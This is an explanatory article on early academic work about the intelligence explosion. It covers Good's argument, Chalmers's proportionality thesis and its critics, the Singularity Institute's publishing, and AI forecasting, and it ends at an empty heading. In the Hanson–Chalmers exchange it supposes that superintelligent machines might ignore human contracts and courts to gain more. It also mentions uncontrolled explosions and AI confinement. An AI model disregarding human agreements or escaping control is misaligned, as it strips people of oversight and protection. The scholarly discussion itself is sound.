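# Early academic papers on the intelligence explosion, 2011–2013, and how scholars received them

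## What were the intelligence-explosion papers of 2011 to 2013?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea around 1960. Between 2011 and 2013, the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and researchers sympathetic to it presented the argument to academic readers in an edited book, journals and technical reports. The largest group of papers appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues edited for Springer. Philosophers, computer scientists and an economist replied to the chapters in the same book. Throughout this period, it remained unclear how much further intelligence a gain in intelligence would produce. Machines that improve machines could far surpass humans if each gain led to another large one, but the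 process may slow to a stop if the gains shrink.

### Good's argument

Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dated Good's first version of the idea to 1959, but the passage that later authors quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
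2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Shortened versions of the passage omit that condition, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept it when he later quoted Good. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the four steps don't specify a date, since they describe what would follow if such a machine existed.

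Step 3 is stronger than it looks. If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, it represents the best that human designers can do, and a designer better than any human ought to be able to beat it. Step 4 is the weak point. Suppose a machine scores 100 on an ability scale and its first redesign adds 10 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the score never passes 120. If each redesign instead adds ten percent to the current score, the score doubles in a little over seven rounds and keeps doubling. Good's premises allow both cases, which differ in the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much further intelligence results when a gain in intelligence is used to improve intelligence. The first case has diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of effort yields less than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's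 co-founder, wrote a 2013 report on returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Good also left out how long each round of improvement takes. If each new machine takes ten years because it needs a factory or an experiment, even steady ten-percent gains will take about seventy years to double the machines' ability. A step like that is a bottleneck: it limits the whole process because nobody can speed it up.

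In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) suspected that returns would be high near the human level, based on the timetable of evolution. Humans had spent only a small share of evolutionary history in human form, so Good inferred that the main difficulty was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would raise the cost by only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The timetable is weak evidence, since evolution was not directed at building intelligence and the time it took need not reflect the difficulty for an engineer.

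### A different argument, from trends

Most readers around 2011 would have known these ideas as the technological singularity, a looser term for a radical break in history that accelerating technology brings about. An intelligence explosion is one version of it. The singularity's best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and put the date at about 2045. In their overview chapter, Eden and colleagues set out the reasoning as an "Argument from Acceleration". Its premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last several more decades, and that, if it does, technology will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely.

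Kurzweil's argument extrapolates from curves, so it depends on those curves continuing. Theodore Modis, a futurist who contributed a sceptical chapter to the book, held that technological growth follows an S-shape, which looks exponential for a while and then levels off. If Modis is right, Kurzweil's argument loses its second premise. Good's argument still holds, because it rests on a mechanism (better designers make better designers) that would work after a century of slow progress or a decade of fast progress. The Institute's authors recognised this. In their chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon declined to assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress would speed up. Criticisms of Kurzweil therefore often didn't apply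 to their work, though S-curves can also be an objection to Good's argument if the gain from each redesign levels off.

### What the authors meant by intelligence

Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization," meaning how well it brings the world into line with its preferences, across many kinds of environment, relative to the resources it uses. They included resources because two systems may achieve the same results while one uses far more computing time, and the one that uses less seems more intelligent. A machine needs neither consciousness nor a human-like mind to be intelligent in this sense. They called the definition a useful starting point that later work could improve. It has no unit, so nobody can use it to say whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another, which makes returns hard to measure.

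Human-level AI is a system that matches humans in virtually all domains of interest. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did not qualify because, as Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote, it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human in virtually all domains. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, whether a system changes itself or designs successors, so that each gain helps produce the next. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humans and remain so as it improves itself.

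Whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking, is hard to classify. Muehlhauser and Salamon counted it as one route to AI, while Eden and colleagues grouped it with human enhancement.

### The Singularity Institute turns to academic venues

Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute in 2000. For a decade it reached people mainly through its website, the online community LessWrong, and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about a thousand people. The Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists its foundational publications, beginning with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), neither of which he wrote for a journal. Some work was academic, including two chapters by Yudkowsky in a scholarly volume on global catastrophic risks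 that Bostrom co-edited.

In March 2011 Muehlhauser, who did not yet work at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), complained on LessWrong that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. His post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (Muehlhauser 2011), gave five reasons to change that. Donors could tell journal papers from conference papers, and journal papers would make the Institute look "less cult-like". Its staff would also spend less time on the same elementary questions, able outsiders might start working on Friendly AI, and critics would find mistakes worth fixing. Much of the post gave practical advice about language. Yudkowsky had used "volition" to mean what a person would choose if fully informed, although philosophers already had a large and precise literature on that idea. He also wrote "spread" and "muddle" where a philosopher would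 have written "uncertainty" and "inconsistency". Muehlhauser thought a journal would reject such a paper for its vocabulary, whatever its merits.

A month later Muehlhauser posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). His reasons were that web articles had drawn more attention than journal articles, that journal articles took a lot of time and money, that journals discouraged novelty, and that it was easier to influence established academics. Carl Shulman, soon to be a researcher at the Institute, replied in the comments in favour of mainstream venues.

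The Institute never quite settled how much of its research to publish in journals. Its August 2011 plan listed public-facing research among the top priorities for 2011 and 2012, expecting that more publications would improve its credibility and so help it raise funds and attract researchers. In December, Muehlhauser, by then executive director, told supporters in a *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that most output should still be blog posts and working papers, since journal publication could delay a result by four months to two years. He guessed that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written" because the thinking was done but nobody was free to write it up.

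In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) judged the Institute's case for its work to be wrong and poorly argued, and its number of publications per person to be low. One objection was to the assumption that an advanced AI would be an agent pursuing its own goals. Karnofsky thought it could just as well be a tool, like a route planner that ranks the options and leaves the driving to the user. Supporters had recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter to Karnofsky as the clearest statement of the Institute's position, but the assumption appears there without an argument too. Karnofsky also briefly questioned self-improvement, writing that the idea sounds powerful but that self-improving algorithms had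 not led to many explosions in software so far.

Karnofsky was assessing a charity and claimed no expertise in AI, so his post is better evidence about the Institute's writing than about machines. Muehlhauser largely conceded the criticism of the writing, replying that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". The criticism shows that the problem Muehlhauser had described in 2011 was real and that one survey chapter had not solved it. It cannot explain the turn to academic venues, because the authors' deadline for the Springer book had passed seven months before the post.

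By the time the book appeared, the Singularity Institute had changed its name and was moving towards mathematics. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection with four participants (MIRI, 2013). Singularity University, a separate body, bought the Singularity Summit that December, and the Institute agreed to rename itself to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

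### How *Singularity Hypotheses* came about

The initiative for the book came from outside the Institute. In April 2010, Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, issued a call for papers for a conference track on the singularity, part of a European meeting on computing and philosophy in Munich that October. The call listed the nature of an intelligence explosion among its topics (Eden 2010). In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman, who was part of the Institute's circle, urged LessWrong readers to submit, because good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field", and passed on word that the Institute might pay for travel.

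Three philosophers joined Eden on the book: Moor of Dartmouth College, Johnny Søraker of the University of Twente and Eric Steinhart of William Paterson University. Their call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, asked for extended abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words by 15 January 2011 and full essays of about 7,000 words by 30 September. The tentative date for decisions was "30 February 2012" [sic]. The editors sent contributors fifteen questions to help them turn the singularity into a coherent and falsifiable conjecture. The printed book's title used the plural, "Hypotheses".

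In *About the Volume*, Eden and colleagues described both the essays and the commentaries as peer-reviewed. Review for an edited book is usually less strict than review for a journal, since the people who solicit the essays commonly also arrange the refereeing and need enough essays to fill the book. The commentaries partly make up for this. They are short signed replies printed after the chapters, and the book has 21 of them, covering 17 of its 20 chapters. They let readers see at least some of the objections, which a journal's confidential reports do not. Many of the commentators were on the opposing side of the debate. The economist Robin Hanson answered Muehlhauser and Salamon, Kurzweil answered Modis, and Yudkowsky answered a chapter whose authors thought progress was slowing down.

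After the editors' overview, the chapters fall into four parts. Four chapters in Part I argue that machine superintelligence is probable. They include Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter and one in which the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answer objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Part II covers the values and behaviour of such machines. It includes a chapter by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI and one by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, the Institute's director of development, which the Institute also circulated under a different title, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Part III covers enhanced humans and emulated brains.

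Part IV, which has the most chapters, is devoted to the sceptics. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that the pace of change is already falling, and Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compare belief in the singularity to fideism, religious faith that treats evidence as irrelevant. Another chapter reprints the 2009 interim report of a panel convened by the main American AI society.

*Singularity Hypotheses* has a 2012 copyright date, and many authors cite its chapters under that year, but according to Springer's page for the book, the e-book came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardcover ten days later. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter already carries the Institute's new name. Most of the reviews that Springer prints on the same page are warm, though the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted one omission, the question of whether the kind of recursive self-improvement that a singularity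 would require might be provably impossible.

### The main papers

The philosopher David Chalmers had already published a long analysis of the argument in a journal in 2010. The editors also announced it for the book on their *References* (2010) page, but it was not among the final chapters. In 2013 the renamed Institute issued two long technical reports, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. The second surveyed proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, including regulating or abandoning the research, confining an AI, and designing its goals to be safe.

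| Published | Paper | Venue | Type of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Chalmers, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Journal article |
| April 2013 | Muehlhauser and Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Part I | Reviewed chapter; commentary by Hanson |
| April 2013 | Loosemore and Goertzel, "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Part I | Reviewed chapter; commentary by Peter Bishop |
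| April 2013 | Muehlhauser and Helm, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Part II | Reviewed chapter; commentary by Jordi Vallverdú |
| April 2013 | Yudkowsky, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Part II | Reviewed chapter; commentary by Colin Allen |
| April 2013 | Plebe and Perconti, "The Slowdown Hypothesis" | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Part IV | Reviewed chapter; commentary by Yudkowsky |
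| April 2013 | Bringsjord and colleagues, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Part IV | Reviewed chapter; commentaries by Vernor Vinge and Michael Anissimov |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | MIRI | Institute's own technical report |
| 2013 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* | MIRI; later the journal *Physica Scripta* | Institute's own technical report, then a journal article |

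## What did philosophers make of David Chalmers's version of the argument?

David Chalmers was best known for his work on consciousness when he spoke about the intelligence explosion at the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit in New York. The talk grew into *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers 2010), a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers thought that academics had neglected Good's idea, perhaps because it sounded speculative. He set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

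Some philosophers dismissed the argument. Massimo Pigliucci heard a version of the talk in November 2009 and wrote on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers's problem was that "he reads too much science fiction". The journal's contributors discussed the argument at greater length.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

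1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. A limit on the capacity itself doesn't count as a defeater, because otherwise the conclusion would be trivially true.

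Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings in enough detail that the copy behaves intelligently, which is called whole brain emulation. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so he could set aside the dispute over whether a computer could understand anything or be conscious. A machine that only acted like a superintelligence would, on his view, change the world just as much.

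To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers introduced the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since past a certain point improving it only makes the copy more faithful. But engineers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. If the first AI were an emulation, Chalmers expected that fast or numerous emulated researchers would soon find an extendible method.

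### The proportionality thesis

In the step from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers made Good's argument quantitative. The first machine more intelligent than any human will also be more intelligent than its designer, by an amount δ. If that machine can design a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, the series will eventually pass any level of intelligence, including superintelligence. Chalmers suggested treating δ as a ratio. If each machine is ten percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence will increase a hundredfold within 49 generations.

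All but one assumption in this step follows from definitions and mathematical induction. That assumption, which Chalmers called a "proportionality thesis", is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the terms of the previous section, this means that returns on cognitive reinvestment don't diminish. Chalmers described it as the "most crucial assumption in the argument" and saw how it could fail. The gains might halve with each generation, so that intelligence levels off. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

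The proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who would deny that intelligence is a single thing, replacing intelligence with any capacity G, such as programming ability. Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G explodes if humans can build a system with more G than they have, and if G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever a later system *a* has more G than a later system *b*. This inequality is the proportionality thesis in symbols. The result matters only if G also correlates with abilities that people care about, such as doing science.

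Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was thin. He thought that a ten percent gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that improved the next generation by more than ten percent. His example was Alan Turing, whose design ability was fairly close to an average person's, but who could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. The example suggests that small differences between designers can decide whether something gets designed at all. It doesn't show how intelligent the resulting design is, or that the next designer could do the same, and Turing relied heavily on other people's mathematics and engineering. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thought it more likely that people or machines would decide not to build the successors.

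### Who replied

Chalmers gave the talk again at a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Uziel Awret, who became the guest editor, recalled in *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers agreed at a party afterwards that the talk would suit a special issue of the journal. The invited and submitted replies filled two issues in 2012 and formed philosophers' largest response to the idea in these years.

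*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012) lists 26 contributions. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, among them Nick Bostrom, Daniel Dennett, Jesse Prinz and Susan Schneider, and eight AI researchers, among them Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The rest included a physicist, a neuroscientist, an economist and two writers. By Chalmers's rough count, four contributors endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely and another eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholehearted sceptics.

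That tally is poor evidence of what philosophers in general thought. The editor had invited many of the contributors, and several also worked on *Singularity Hypotheses*. Robin Hanson, Ben Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil and Selmer Bringsjord wrote for the book, and Eric Steinhart co-edited it. Fewer than half of the replies were mainly about whether a singularity or AI would happen. According to Imprint Academic's contents list for the first issue, Barry Dainton's article on simulated worlds runs to 44 pages and McDermott's attack on the argument runs to six. Chalmers thought that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics, McDermott, Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, had dealt with his premises in detail. Bringsjord objected that ordinary computers cannot create machines of a more powerful computational class.

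### What evolution shows about the difficulty of AI

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman, by then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom considered the claim that evolution proves AI to be feasible. They pointed to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only observers can collect the evidence. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion. In a large enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and everyone who asks how hard it was lives on one of those planets. They would see that evolution had produced intelligence, just as they would if it happened on one planet in ten. So the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't by itself show that it evolves easily.

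One way round the problem is the self-indication assumption, a rule that gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten rather than one in a billion, there are a hundred million times as many inhabited planets, so the rule increases the weight of the first hypothesis relative to the second by that factor. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is sound.

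Octopuses, crows and elephants became clever along separate lines of descent from something like a flatworm, and no observer selection effect required them to do so. Slides by Shulman, hosted by MIRI, give three possible explanations: human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, the step from a chimpanzee's or a crow's intelligence to a human's may be the hard one, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, a piece of luck that observers were bound to find in their past. The animal evidence therefore doesn't settle how hard the step to human intelligence was.

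Even if evolution's route to intelligence is easy, copying it could take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that matching all the computation in the evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law, according to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an article on the Alignment Forum.

Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that the animals were useful evidence. But he took the worry about selection effects seriously enough to give the argument from evolution a secondary role and rely on brain emulation to support the first premise. This concession left the later premises unchanged. The selection effect weakens Good's 1962 inference that, because humans evolved so recently and quickly, intelligence must be easy to increase near the human level. Even if the last step was very lucky, those who exist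 because of it would still find that it had happened in time.

### McDermott and the hard problems of computer science

McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, denied that the argument showed that machines would reach superintelligence. He first argued that if each gain in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, intelligence approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions excluded this, because each machine had to be at least δ ahead of its designer. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether machines can keep producing successors that far ahead. Chalmers went on to acknowledge that the proportionality thesis assumes they can.

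McDermott also held that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument relied on extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, which requires just a small extension. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to think of new methods.

In a separate report, McDermott (2012) turned this objection into a theorem, stated informally in the title: "There are no 'extendible methods' in David Chalmers's sense unless P = NP". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. If the two classes differ, as most computer scientists expect, some problems have answers that are quick to check, but no program can solve those problems quickly in every case.

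Muehlhauser and Salamon answered McDermott's theorem in a footnote to their chapter for the Springer book. His formal version of an extendible method required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the problems up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes within NP, with the size growing at each step. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines improve until they far outperform humans. So Muehlhauser and Salamon could agree that P probably differs from NP and still deny that this counted against an explosion. Muehlhauser later said he had sent McDermott the footnote and that McDermott agreed with it.

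The footnote's answer is sound. Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is a standard example of a hard problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Yet ordinary software finds close to the shortest route through thousands of towns, and does it far better than a person with a map. The same mathematical limits also apply to human brains. If they ruled out large differences in intelligence, the difference between a human and a mouse would be hard to explain.

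McDermott's objection survives as a worry about how much work it would take to design a better mind. If the only method were to try every combination of yes-or-no design choices, each extra choice would double the work, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices. Real designers search much more cleverly than this, but the theorem doesn't establish how much more cleverly a superhuman designer could search. If the improvement were small, the returns to intelligence would diminish, even though an explosion would not be impossible.

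Chalmers wrote that even if the algorithms did reach a limit near the human level, speed and numbers might still produce something close to superintelligence, such as a being that could do in a second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. The example is less persuasive than it sounds, because the project's physicists had to wait for factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have shortened that wait.

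### Hutter on speed and scales

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's article but thought it had avoided saying what intelligence is. He imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world running on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it, and it may then look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Speed has exploded, but neither group has seen an explosion of intelligence. If the computing power goes into adding more minds instead, each individual stays as limited as before, and it isn't obvious that a larger society is more intelligent.

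Chalmers was more inclined to think that someone would notice. He thought an expanding computer civilisation would affect its neighbours, at least briefly, and insiders would probably have some process that had not sped up to compare themselves with. He accepted that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which to call intelligence.

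Hutter's discussion of measurement is more damaging to the proportionality thesis. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had given every possible agent a score between zero and one. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Because intelligence has a ceiling on this scale, proportionate gains can't continue indefinitely. A machine that scored 0.5 could improve by ten percent only seven times before the next step exceeded the maximum, while one that scored 0.001 could do so 72 times. How far machines could surpass humans therefore depends on where humans fall on the scale, which Hutter didn't know. He doubted that people were already near the top but couldn't rule it out.

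A change of scale can also make steady progress look like an explosion. Hutter imagined a chess program whose score *I* rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the same program's score goes to infinity. Hutter found the original scale more natural, since a program that scores 0.999 plays almost as well as a perfect one. Chalmers had already noted that his argument would fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one, and asked for a measure that agrees with people's intuitions. But it is hard to judge by intuition whether one superhuman machine is ten percent more intelligent than another, and without a way to decide, the proportionality thesis has no definite meaning.

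### Hanson and Dennett: was the argument needed?

Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but saw little use for the reasoning behind it. In *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict* (Hanson 2012), he argued that extending historical trends was enough to predict vastly greater mental capacities within centuries. He also thought the conflicts Chalmers feared between more and less capable beings were familiar, because younger generations have always come to outperform older ones, who would like to keep their wealth and have their values respected. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recommended a familiar remedy, the strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which let the old save for later and pay the young to keep up old loyalties. If contract law were deeply entrenched, he argued, machines would hesitate to break it for fear of undermining the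 larger order that depended on it.

Chalmers thought the comparison failed because the gap in power would be much larger. The machines might gain more by ignoring the contract than from anything humans could offer, and they might have little reason to respect human courts. He mentioned what had happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Contracts would help only if the machines already had suitable values, so people would first have to solve the problem of giving them those values.

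Hanson had a better case on the trends than Chalmers allowed. Chalmers calculated that three centuries of the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade, would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best. He also argued that the growth of human culture had taken 100,000 years to produce a gap as large as the one between a human and a mouse, and that Hanson gave no reason to expect another such gap within centuries. But Hutter's paper quotes economic figures from Hanson's earlier work, in which the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. On those figures, the economy doubled roughly 25 times in the past 100,000 years and would double another 20 times in the next 300 with no further acceleration. The figures can't show, however, that a society with a million times the output is more intelligent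 in Chalmers's sense.

Dennett rejected the framing altogether. His reply, "The Mystery of David Chalmers", praised the article's clarity and then called it a mystery story, "a cunningly devised intellectual trap", in the excerpt printed by the blog Man Without Qualities (2012). Dennett thought the real subject was Chalmers's view that consciousness is a further fact beyond all the physical facts about a brain, and he spent most of the reply on that view. Chalmers called this a misreading because the view played only a marginal part in the article.

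Chalmers found only one concrete objection in Dennett's paper, that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred and would distort what it measured. He answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This deals with the charge of irrelevance, but it doesn't supply the measure that Hutter's examples require. Chalmers also wrote that it would be nice to see Dennett bring his more serious side to the singularity. In March 2019 the two debated in Brooklyn, before more than 1,200 people, whether superintelligence is impossible. Brockman (2019) introduced the event in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*

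### The neglected premise

After 26 replies, Chalmers recorded "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander may have come close. Awret's introduction attributes to him the view that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly contradicts the thesis. In his answer to Aleksander, Chalmers instead discussed how far off AI was and whether designing a superhuman mind would require complete knowledge of one's own. The philosopher David Thorstad later made the growth assumptions a main target of his criticism.

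In Chalmers's reply, the most pointed challenge to the thesis comes from outside the symposium. A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley noted that Good's reasoning might also apply to teaching. If someone trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is ten percent better may not produce pupils who are ten percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually make the returns diminish. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that teachers must work with the brains their pupils were born with, whereas a machine that designs machines can change the hardware and the algorithms too. That removes one known cause of diminishing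 returns, but there could be others.

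## Why did the survey chapters expect an intelligence explosion?

Muehlhauser and Salamon listed the freedom to redesign hardware and algorithms among the advantages of machines in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", their chapter for Eden and colleagues. They wrote it as a short survey for newcomers and referred readers to Chalmers for the full argument. They argued that there is a substantial chance that humans will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if humans do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

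In "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", Loosemore and Goertzel were more confident. They argued that if someone built human-level AI, an explosion would very likely follow.

Muehlhauser and Salamon did not assume that technological trends would continue, and they also avoided telling a detailed story about the future, because a story with many probable steps can still be improbable. For example, ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. They looked instead for outcomes that several different paths lead to, as with the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. Brain emulation might lead to an explosion, and so might software that people write from scratch. Having many paths makes it more probable that human-level AI will be built, but it does less to support the claim that an explosion will follow, because every path later depends on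 the same assumption that gains in intelligence keep producing further gains.

### Forecasts without a reliable method

Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed the usual ways of predicting when AI will arrive and found none reliable. Experts' long-range forecasts are often little better than those of laypeople. Hardware trends are of limited use because AI also needs software, though they are more useful for predicting brain emulation, which would copy software that evolution has already produced. Nobody knows how to divide up and weigh human abilities, so counting the ones that programs have matched isn't reliable either. Extrapolating from yearly progress can also mislead, because progress can speed up. A man who digs 100 metres of a 10-kilometre ditch on the first day seems to need 100 days, but he will finish much sooner if 20 more diggers join him and they all get backhoes.

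The chapters' most explicit model is in a footnote. It treats the arrival of AI as a yearly toss of a weighted coin whose weighting is unknown. By 2012, 56 years had passed without AI since the Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting. If the yearly chance were 10%, the probability of 56 failures in a row would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. If it were 1%, the probability would be 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%. Someone who had thought these two chances equally likely in 1956 should by 2012 have favoured 1% by about 200 to 1. If the yearly chance were one in a million, 56 failures would be almost certain, but still less than twice as probable as with a 1% chance. The long wait was therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but very weak evidence about whether the expected wait was a century or a million years.

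The model needs starting probabilities to produce a forecast. In the footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every yearly chance of success between zero and one as equally likely. After 56 years without success, the rule gives about a 61% chance of AI by 2100. If the count begins in 2008, the year of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which they also mentioned as a possible start, the chance is about 95%. The rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too optimistic for either starting date. They offered the model only as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence.

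They concluded that nobody should be 90% confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it wouldn't, which allows any probability from 10% to 90%. They called even this claim "not scientific", because technological forecasting wasn't advanced enough, but thought it reasonable. In the LessWrong comments on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, one reader couldn't see how the conclusion followed from the discussion before it, and another asked for a probability distribution, which the published chapter doesn't include. The low end of the 10% to 90% range now looks less plausible than the high end. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

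One of Muehlhauser and Salamon's reasons has not held up well. The published chapter counts two theoretical designs among the difficult breakthroughs that researchers had already made: Hutter's AIXI and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, and their developers find out whether a change is useful by testing it. The chapter's list of things that might speed up AI was a better guide. It noted that the greatest leaps in speech recognition and translation had come from massive datasets, not from faster hardware or cleverer hand-written algorithms. In the book's next chapter, Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, came closer still. He expected general AI to come from deep learning, which uses many-layered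 networks, together with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

### What machines have that people lack

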